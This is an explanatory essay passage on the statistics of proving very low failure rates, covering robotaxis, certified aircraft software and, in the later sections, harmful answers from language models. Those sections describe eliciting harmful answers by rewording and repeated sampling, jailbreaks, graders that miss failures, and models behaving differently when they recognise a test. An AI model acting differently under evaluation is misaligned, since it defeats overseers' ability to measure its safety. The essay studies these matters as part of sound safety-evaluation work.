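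An independent study of older data supports the general picture. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examines about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It excludes duplicate reports and scrapes that no human driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

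The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. In February 2026, the Chinese operator Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but, as Understanding AI notes, the Chinese government publishes no crash data, so that mileage cannot be used to bound Apollo Go's crash rate.

Waymo's record is also still too short to show that it meets the EU's criterion. At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, its 271.3 million miles are about 18 million hours. Showing 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. For ASIL D, 18 million hours is about 1.5% of what the proven-in-use route requires.

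### One component, one release

A crash rate depends on everything that helps prevent crashes, including several kinds of sensor, the planning software, other road users, and the staff who can assist the car in unusual situations when it sends a request. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. At 15 miles per hour, the 95% upper bound is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ such crashes per hour. This bound applies to the whole service, and the miss rate of its pedestrian detector could be far higher or far lower.

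It could be higher because other parts of the system may catch what the detector misses, or lower because a car can hit a pedestrian even when the detector misses nothing. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The company says the car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before the impact, so it had evidently detected something. Understanding AI questions whether the car should have been driving more cautiously there, which is a matter of planning rather than perception.

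To get evidence about the detector from the fleet, engineers would have to review recorded encounters and count how often it missed a pedestrian, whether or not a crash followed. The fleet's miles could supply those encounters, which would include far more misses than crashes. The engineers would still need an independent way to establish where the pedestrians were, which brings back the problem of wrong labels.

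The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research and says, correctly, that dividing the miles between releases would weaken the statistics. A release that drove 17 million miles in one month with no serious-injury crash would have a 95% upper bound of 0.18 such crashes per million miles, compared with the human benchmark of 0.21. That month would barely show that the release is better than human drivers on serious injuries. To show the same for deaths, the release would have to stay in service unchanged for about 16 months.

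Earlier releases provide some evidence about the next one if the company develops and checks them all in the same way. The sample-size formula doesn't account for the company's process, so that has to be judged separately. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether a release is ready, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

Pooled miles can also hide a fault that appears only in particular conditions. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo's June recall followed several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. In November, California ordered the company off the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The two problems may have had different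 causes, but both look like systematic failures.

The favourable crash rates are not evidence about those conditions, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets. It has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison there. In the calculation for the stop-sign detector, freeway roadworks would belong in the term for use outside the scope, where the cautious assumption is that every case is a failure.

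## Flight-critical systems: one catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Aviation's strictest limit allows one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A catastrophic failure kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Showing at 95% confidence that an aircraft system meets this limit would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, about 170 times the roughly 18 million hours that Waymo's driverless cars have driven. Nobody tests an airliner for that long before it carries passengers, so its approval has to rest on evidence other than test hours.

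### Where the billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's own systems. They reasoned that in a new design all the systems together should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking this meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, such as a complete loss of pitch control, and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text, describes the figure of a hundred as chosen "arbitrarily".

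According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of suffering a particular failure at least once in 30 years if the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. If all hundred conditions occurred exactly at that limit, there would be about ten catastrophic accidents on average in the same fleet over that period, so the scheme relies on most of the conditions being much rarer. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

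### Hours and landings

Engineers normally calculate the average probability of a failure per flight hour by dividing its probability during a typical flight by the length of that flight. For a function that matters only during landing, this average can understate the risk. Suppose a landing system fails catastrophically once in 100 million landings. The average is 10⁻⁹ per hour for ten-hour flights, which meets the limit, but 10⁻⁸ per hour for one-hour flights, which does not, even though the risk per landing is the same.

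The FAA closes this gap by applying the limit per flight to such functions and treating every flight as one hour long. A landing system may therefore fail at most about once in a billion landings. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion landings without a failure, or about 1,600 years for a thousand aircraft that each land five times a day.

### What DAL A leaves out

The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to a failure condition. Software built to DAL A must meet requirements for how it is developed, but no failure rate of its own.

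Littlewood and Strigini quote the committee drafting DO-178B, the predecessor of today's software standard, in 1992. The committee had examined methods for estimating the probability of software errors and found none reliable enough, so its draft set no numerical limit on that probability. Littlewood and Strigini object that if 10⁻⁹ comes from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it has to cover every cause of a crash, including bad software. That seems right, but a regulator who accepts this argument is left with a requirement that nobody can check.

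### The hours that testing would take

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to wait to see a single failure. Their example system is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. A single failure would also give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

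Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing needed by much. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment, fitted a trend to the failure rate after each repair, and extended it to the required level. Finding the last fault alone would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

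Testing can take less time if the function acts rarely and each test is quick. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. They thought this irrelevant to flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second. A landing function is a more promising case, because each approach can count as one trial. If a computer could simulate an approach in one second, 3 billion approaches would take 95 years on one machine, or a month on about 1,100. The main obstacle is therefore the simulator's accuracy rather than computing power, because the failure probability in simulation would have to match the real one to within a billionth.

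### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should believe after a long test without failures. Suppose a system has run for t hours, and that beforehand the engineer considered every failure rate λ equally likely. After the test, belief in a rate λ is proportional to e^(−λt), so high rates have become implausible. A system with rate λ survives another s hours with probability e^(−λs). Averaging this over the engineer's belief gives

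chance of surviving s more hours = t / (t + s).

When s equals t, the chance is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand, and about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it would first need a billion hours of testing without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely is unrealistic. They therefore looked for other priors that would let an engineer believe, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system had an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the engineer already gave it a 46% chance before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

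### Why no confidence level helps

Claiming the same rate with less confidence shortens the required test, but not enough to make it practical. The formula from the train case, T = ln(1/δ)/λ, gives the failure-free test time needed to claim a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at confidence 1 − δ.

| Confidence | Failure-free hours | Time for ten aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.0 billion | 34,000 years |
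| 50% | 693 million | 7,900 years |
| 10% | 105 million | 1,200 years |
| 1% | 10 million | 115 years |

Even the test in the last row is impractical, and 1% confidence provides almost no assurance, because a system with a failure rate slightly above the limit would pass 99 times out of 100.

Requiring more confidence increases the number of failure-free landings needed. Under the worst-case rule from the Sizewell B case, the bound on the chance of failure is roughly the claimed rate plus the doubt, meaning the probability that the claim is wrong. For that sum to be 10⁻⁹ per landing, the doubt must be below one in a billion. Even with the 10⁻⁹ divided between the two to minimize the number of landings, this takes about 25 billion failure-free landings.

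Switching between the two meanings of confidence doesn't change the conclusion either. With the flat prior, the engineer's doubt after t hours that the rate is below λ is e^(−λt), the same as the frequentist figure. With other priors, unless they are very strong, Littlewood and Strigini expect the two approaches to agree to within a factor of ten, while feasible tests fall short of the target by a factor of thousands.

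### Beliefs that do not come from testing

If testing cannot supply the confidence, it has to come from what engineers know about the design. One source is mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that such proofs are manageable only if designers keep the system simple from the start. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof may contain a mistake, in which case the failure rate could be anything, though they expected better tools to reduce this risk. They see a more serious problem in that a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They thought proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem. A runway detector is an unlikely candidate, because designers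 train a network to find the runway when nobody can specify in terms of pixels what one looks like.

Another proposed way to reach such low failure rates is to use diverse channels, which are separately written programs that do the same job. Butler and Finelli imagine three such programs that run once a second and vote, each wrong once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without assuming independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Testing cannot settle whether the programs fail independently. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about once in 3 billion hours. If the programs instead failed together once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.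 When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A manufacturer's good record is not enough evidence either. If all of its previous n systems met the target, and nobody knows anything else about its methods, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, the next system still has a 4.5% chance of missing the target.

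The strongest reply relies on the belief that a system may contain no faults at all. Testing does little to strengthen this belief, but holding it reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a program is free of faults and assumes the worst about the other 10%. The engineer then needs about 39 million failure-free hours, instead of a billion, to bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to 10⁻⁹. With 99% belief, the requirement falls to 3.7 million hours, which an airliner fleet can accumulate in service but not before entering it.

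The difference is larger over a long service life. After a million failure-free hours, the flat prior gives a system about a 1% chance of surviving the next 100 million. For the engineer with the 90% belief, the chance is at least 90%, and nearly all of that comes from the belief. This argument can't be made for a network that has already made mistakes on its test images.

### When a certified claim is wrong

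Approval therefore rests on an argument, and arguments can be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), apply the worst-case rule to a newly certified aircraft. Suppose a regulator is 99% sure that the probability of a catastrophe is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight, and certain that it is no worse than 10⁻³. The bound on the risk of the next flight is

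0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

ten thousand times the claimed figure. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻¹² would leave the result unchanged, because nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt.

In an earlier talk, *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023) assumed 90% confidence and no limit on how bad a wrong claim could be, which gives a bound of about 0.1 per flight. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) supposes that 10% of new airliner types have an accident rate of one in 100 flights, which gives an average of about one in 1,000 across new types. These percentages were chosen to show the arithmetic, and new airliners crash far less often than once in 1,000 flights.

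One such claim failed for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and pushed the nose down. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service, none for as long as two years. Even if all had flown day and night for two years, they would have flown only 7 million hours. Two crashes in 7 million hours is a rate nearly 300 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the true rate must have been several times higher.

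Boeing had not classed a malfunction of that software as catastrophic, so it did not have to show that the malfunction met the 10⁻⁹ target. The mistake was in judging what a failure would do, so a more careful calculation of failure rates would not have exposed it.

One disaster does not show how often certified claims are wrong, because people remember the aircraft type that crashed and forget those that did not. Strigini and his co-authors plan to study airworthiness directives, the orders regulators issue when they find a dangerous flaw in an aircraft already in service. These should give a better estimate, although many concern worn or badly made parts and so are weak evidence about design. For now, one can only try plausible values. If one claim in a hundred is wrong, and a wrong claim means one crash in a million hours, the average risk is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is far lower than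 the bounds in the talks, but ten times the certified figure.

Strigini recommends "backup claims" to limit the effect of doubt about the main claim. An engineer who claims a rate of 10⁻⁷ may also have evidence that the rate is no worse than 10⁻⁴ even if the main argument fails. With 10% doubt about the main claim, a fully trustworthy backup reduces the bound from 10⁻³ in his example to about 10⁻⁵. Safe operation then lowers the bound further, but slowly. Starting from 80% confidence in 10⁻⁵ per flight, it takes about 1,000 accident-free flights to justify believing even 10⁻⁴. This is a good reason to introduce a new aircraft type in small numbers, so that few people are exposed while the doubt is greatest.

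### Finding the runway

Researchers have begun to apply conformal prediction to landing by camera, a task that would fall under these rules. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, study the first of three steps, in which a network draws a box around the runway. The second step finds the runway's corners inside the box, and the third calculates the aircraft's position from the corners. If the box cuts off part of the runway, corners may be missing, and with fewer than three corners the position becomes unreliable.

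Two standard detectors scored 97% and 98% on the usual measure, which requires only a large overlap between the predicted and true boxes. When the box also had to contain the whole runway, they scored about 1%. Conformal prediction corrects this by moving each side of the box outwards. The researchers measured how far each side fell short on calibration images, and used an error level of α/4 for each side so that the total could not exceed α.

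Setting α to 0.3 gave a coverage target of 70%. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, depending on the detector and on whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or a share of the box's size. The stricter score rose to between 53% and 57%. Each side of the box moved by 7 to 12 pixels on average.

A 30% error level is 300 million times the limit of one in a billion, and it applies to each image rather than each landing. The data could not support a claim near that limit. Even if all 2,315 test images were used for calibration, the smallest α with finite margins would be 4/2,316, or about one in 580. An α of 10⁻⁹ would require 4 billion images. The margins also come from boxes that the researchers had matched to real runways, so the guarantee does not cover runways that the detector misses.

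The comparison is harsh because later images or other parts of the system can catch a bad box, as on the train. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a consistency check from satellite navigation to do this. The network estimates its uncertainty about each point on the runway, and the system discards results whose points do not fit together within that uncertainty. But if a quarter of the boxes were dangerous, such checks would have to catch all but one in 250 million of them.

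The images also have to resemble real approaches. Zouzou and colleagues trained on synthetic images and tested on a mixture of synthetic and real ones, so their guarantee holds only for that mixture. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) restricts its landing experiment to approaches from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway, with the wings tilted by at most 10 degrees. *LARD 2.0* (2026), an enlarged version of the runway dataset, adds a band around the permitted approaches to test what happens just outside them. It provides no coverage guarantee but notes that one could be added.

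### A quarter of a second's warning

Test pilots deliberately fly manoeuvres that may become dangerous, because nobody yet knows exactly how the aircraft will respond. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, adapted their earlier warning system for robots to this situation. In the test manoeuvre, the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each way. A run counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half that of gravity. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, compares it with simulated safe and unsafe runs, and signals the pilot to stop if the predicted state is too similar to those in the unsafe runs.

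The researchers built ten monitors, each using 50 unsafe runs from a separate set of simulations, and tested them on 500 further runs. The share of unsafe runs without a timely warning stayed below the chosen limit, as the theory predicts. With only 50 unsafe runs, however, the lowest limit that doesn't require the monitor to warn all the time is 1/51, or about 2%. A limit of one in a million would take nearly a million unsafe runs, which is possible in simulation but not in flight.

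Two assumptions matter more than the number of runs. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, so a warning that counts as timely may still come too late for the pilot to act. The guarantee also depends on the real aircraft being like one more random draw from the simulated ones. Engineers conduct test flights because they are unsure how the aircraft behaves, and if its behaviour lies outside the simulated range, the 2% no longer applies.

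### Rules for learned components

At the end of 2025, aviation authorities were still writing the rules for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had published a concept paper in 2024 on systems that assist people or work alongside them, leaving more independent systems for later. In it, EASA asks developers to define the system's operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and give quantified bounds on how well the model will perform on new data. A PAC-style bound could serve as evidence for the last of these. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into formal guidance.

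The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, were drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It describes a process for developing and approving aircraft products that contain machine learning, so it extends the logic of DAL A, in which developers show that they did the prescribed work, which is meant to justify confidence that a test could never provide.

Existing rules restrict what a network may do alone. The FAA's ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe also covers any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent. Two cameras running copies of the same network would be unlikely to qualify as independent, because if one copy misread a runway, the other would too.

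A second, different source of guidance would help much more than a better network. Suppose an aircraft abandons the landing whenever its camera system and its radio guidance disagree, and the radio guidance is dangerously wrong once in 100,000 landings. If the two go wrong independently, the camera system can be wrong as often as once in 10,000 landings. About 30,000 representative approaches without an error would show, at 95% confidence, that it meets this limit.

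## Language models: a small error rate over billions of requests

An airliner lands only a few times a day, and a second source of guidance can catch its landing camera's errors. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, responds to almost any written request, and its answer usually goes straight to the user. The largest services handle billions of requests a day, so the relevant measure is the error rate multiplied by that volume.

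### From 30,000 test prompts to 10,000 harmful answers

Suppose a developer tests a model on 29,956 prompts drawn at random from the requests it will receive, and none of the answers is harmful. By the formula for failure-free runs, the developer can be 95% confident that at most one answer in 10,000 is harmful. If we treat that bound as a pfd, it would just qualify for SIL 4. At 100 million requests a day, it would mean up to 10,000 harmful answers a day, or 3.65 million a year. The true number could be far lower. With the uniform prior from the Sizewell B case, the expected number is about 3,300 a day.

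Real services can be larger. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. That figure dates from mid-2025, when the service had more than 700 million weekly users, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Superlines, in *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, puts weekly users at over a billion in August 2026, so the current volume is probably higher, but it knows of no newer official message count. At 2.5 billion messages a day, one in 10,000 is 250,000 a day, and the whole 30,000-prompt test is about one second of traffic.

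A single user would hardly notice this rate. The average weekly user in mid-2025 sent roughly 3.6 messages a day and would get a harmful answer about once in eight years. That may be acceptable for bad cooking advice, but not for instructions that help someone kill a stranger, because an answer to any user's request could harm the stranger.

For a target of one harmful answer a year, the tolerable rate per request is one divided by the year's requests.

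| Requests a day | Harmful answers a day at one in 10,000 | Rate per request for one a year | Failure-free prompts for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 billion |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 110 billion |
| 2.5 billion | 250,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 2.7 trillion |

The last column equals three years of traffic, whatever the volume. An average of one event a year still leaves a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. For a 95% chance of a year with none, the rate has to be about 20 times lower, and the test has to cover 58 years of traffic.

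The rate in the bottom row is nine million times lower than 10⁻⁵, the lowest pfd that IEC 61508 allows anyone to claim. But at that rate the service as a whole still has one event a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is too frequent even for SIL 1. As with the train, a claim that a model "meets SIL 4" is meaningless unless it specifies the unit.

### What conformal prediction reaches

Conformal methods for language models work at error levels of a few percent or more. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) selects sets of sentences from a text at error levels α between 0.05 and 0.5, using only 100 labelled examples. Averaged over 400 random splits, coverage stayed within one percentage point of the target on all seven datasets. Coverage from a single calibration set of 100 examples would vary more, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points at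 α = 0.05. The lowest α that 100 examples can support is 1/101, or about 1%.

High coverage can again come from sets that include most of the options. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions, and coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. At 90% coverage, sets from Qwen, the better model, held on average 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic, while sets from Jais held 86% and 89%. Randomly chosen sets would need to hold 90% of the options for the same coverage, so Jais was barely better than chance.

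A system could answer only when one of these sets holds a single option, and abstain otherwise. In English, Qwen would then answer 23% of the questions and Jais 1%. The 90% guarantee would not apply to those answers alone, because it is an average over all questions. If all of Qwen's errors fell among the questions it answered, about 43% of its answers would be wrong.

Work on factuality offers a different kind of guarantee. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), the model produces several candidate answers, and the method keeps a set that includes at least one correct answer with probability 1 − α. The other answers in the set may be wrong, and the guarantee does not limit how dangerous they are. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the standard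 method, when calibrated jointly on questions about inventions and landmarks, met its target overall but not within each topic.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) controls the risk of false claims while the model writes, instead of deleting doubtful claims afterwards. This produces more useful answers, but the proof covers only what happens as the number of calibration samples grows, so it doesn't guarantee the result for a particular small set.

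At ChatGPT's volume, an error level of 5% is about 46 billion times the rate that would produce one event a year. The comparison is harsh because most false claims are harmless. But the sample-size law applies equally to dangerous and trivial errors. To support a rate of one event a year, even the weaker marginal guarantee would need 913 billion labelled answers for calibration, which is a full year of traffic.

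### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get around the law by measuring how close each test prompt came to causing a failure. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that nearly always gets a refusal may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and it is informative even when every answer in the test was safe.

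Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

ln(−ln Q(n)) = c − k ln n,

which is a straight line on suitably scaled paper. The ten worst test prompts fix c and k, and the line then gives Q(n) for a larger n. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then cause harm about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

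In the main experiment, automatically written prompts asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100, 500 or 1,000 test prompts, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

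In place of the missing samples, the method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that the test includes the kinds of prompts that will be worst in use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

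If common prompts carry little information about rare ones, a better forecasting formula can't supply it, so they instead train the model until its scores on a small group of prompts predict its worst scores in a large group. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two constructed settings, and typically by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. However, a kind of prompt missing from the large group probably remains as unpredictable as before.

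Jones and colleagues seem optimistic in suggesting that reaching billions of queries takes "only slightly more extrapolation". Their forecasts cover at most a 5,000-fold increase in prompts, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a year of ChatGPT traffic is a 900-million-fold increase.

### Estimates from inside the model

A second approach uses the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) posed a small version of the problem, which is to estimate how often one particular token (a word or part of a word) will be the model's top choice for the next token when prompts are drawn at random from a given source.

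In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used a benchmark of tiny models with one, two and four layers. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and took the reference values from about 4.3 billion random prompts. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ turned up only about four times, so its reference value is itself rough.

In these models, the choice of token depends on a list of 512 numbers near the end of the computation. An earlier method splits each list into a part that affects the target token and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder, so a thousand prompts give a million pairs. Using these pairs in place of missing samples assumes that the two parts vary independently. This is not quite true, and the method overestimates the probabilities of the rarest tokens.

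Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the event's probability in steps. It finds a level that, say, one list in ten exceeds, generates new lists above that level, and repeats. Nine such steps would reach 10⁻⁹. The new lists come from a fitted distribution instead of real prompts, so the result depends on how well that distribution fits in its far tail, where there is least data to check it. They attribute some severe underestimates to a poor fit there. Their method has less overall bias, but the older one scores better if underestimates carry a heavy penalty, as they would for a safety engineer.

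Producing a single token with a four-layer model is very different from producing a harmful answer with a large model. Even a probability of 10⁻⁹ per request, the bottom of the benchmark's range, would mean 2.5 events a day at ChatGPT's volume.

Other methods handle complete answers from larger models, but only for one prompt at a time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's internal numbers to create an unsafe version that often produces harmful answers. The method weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version writes a harmful answer with probability 0.01 and the original with probability 10⁻⁶, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were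 enough for probabilities near 10⁻⁴.

Liu and colleagues avoid the unsafe version. They pause the model partway through many answers, copy the beginnings that seem to be heading towards harm, drop some of the others, and adjust how much each remaining answer counts so that the estimate stays correct on average.

Both methods reduce the number of answers needed per prompt, but not the number of prompts needed. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings can change a prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer by orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the next. They again extrapolate the tail of a distribution to estimate the risk from untested prompts.

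### Failures that the grader never sees

Millions of test answers are too many for people to read, so developers grade them with keyword searches or another language model. If the grader misses a share m of failures at random, a test in which it finds none supports an upper bound on the failure rate of ε/(1 − m) instead of ε. If it misses half of all failures, a bound of one in 10,000 becomes two in 10,000, and doubling the number of prompts restores the original bound.

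Failures that the grader always misses are different. Suppose that it never recognises harmful answers in a certain language, and that these make up one in 100,000 of all answers. The test then finds none of them, however long it runs. If f is the rate of such failures, the bound becomes

ε/(1 − m) + f,

and more prompts reduce only the first term. At 2.5 billion requests a day, this f alone means 25,000 harmful answers a day. It plays the same part as wrong labels did for the stop-sign detector, and only a better check can limit it. To show at 95% confidence that f is at most one in 100,000, people would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen answers and find no failure that the grader had passed.

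The published experiments have graders with obvious gaps. Jones and colleagues mostly forecast the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, so the same instructions in a different word order count as safe, though they also ran a smaller test with keywords. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models on 9,000 answers each under several definitions of failure, and the ratios between the models' failure rates change with the definition. The forecast number of incidents also changes, because it is the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests.

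### Users who look for the failure

Using a probability of failure on demand (pfd) means assuming that demands arise independently of whether the system can handle them. That is reasonable for a train in fog, since fog doesn't gather where the train's detectors are weakest. But a person who wants a harmful answer from a language model will reword the request until it works, and may then publish the wording.

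The failure rate per request is an average of elicitation probabilities, weighted by how often people send each prompt. A wording that elicits a failure half the time and makes up one request in a billion adds 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the rate. If it spreads until it makes up one request in 100,000, it adds 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten thousand times as much, though the model has not changed. For the train, an engineer could allow for a different mix of encounters in service by multiplying the bound by a fixed factor, but there is no usable limit on that factor when users are hostile.

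Repeating a harmful request can eventually produce a harmful answer, even without clever wording. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

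A model may also change its behaviour if it can recognise a test, as xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) warns. The test answers are then no longer exchangeable with the answers in service, even if the prompts are.

A developer can still bound the rate of accidental harm to ordinary users, and can separately measure how much skill and time an attacker needs. The second measurement is useful, but it isn't a probability per request, so it can't be added to the first.

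### Has anyone set a tolerable rate?

No regulator appears to have published a safety integrity target for general-purpose models. California's law on frontier AI, as quoted in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify a probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet that law and the EU's code of practice, sorts models into tiers by what they could do or help someone do. OpenAI estimates the probability of some harms, but decides whether a model has reached a tier partly by "holistic judgment".

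*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers mostly define acceptable risk by capability thresholds, which they use as proxies for the likelihood and severity of harm.

xAI came closest to a number. In August 2025 it made deployment conditional on a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and on a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. By the reactor engineers' formula, 59 refusals in a row would establish the first figure at 95% confidence. The figure applies to each restricted query, so the daily harm depends on how many people ask. It also offers little protection against repetition: if attempts are independent, someone facing a 5% answer rate has a better than even chance within 14 tries.

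*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post, calls the thresholds "near-meaningless". It also points out that xAI did not specify whether the 1 in 20 had to hold against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The December 2025 version kept both numbers. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect in June, omits them and describes the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios as difficult to predict.

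The main argument for setting a rate is that it would be easier to enforce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", when applied to help with biological weapons, are not quantitative enough to enforce consistently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that testing what a model can do does not necessarily replace estimating the risk. Publishing a rate would also require a developer to state how much harm it accepts, and outsiders could then work out whether its tests were anywhere near long enough.

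An error rate that nobody can check may lend false precision to a guess. Aviation's software committee declined to set one for that reason, and hostile users make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an aspiration and says they are unlikely to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power easily, because new levels of capability bring new complexity.

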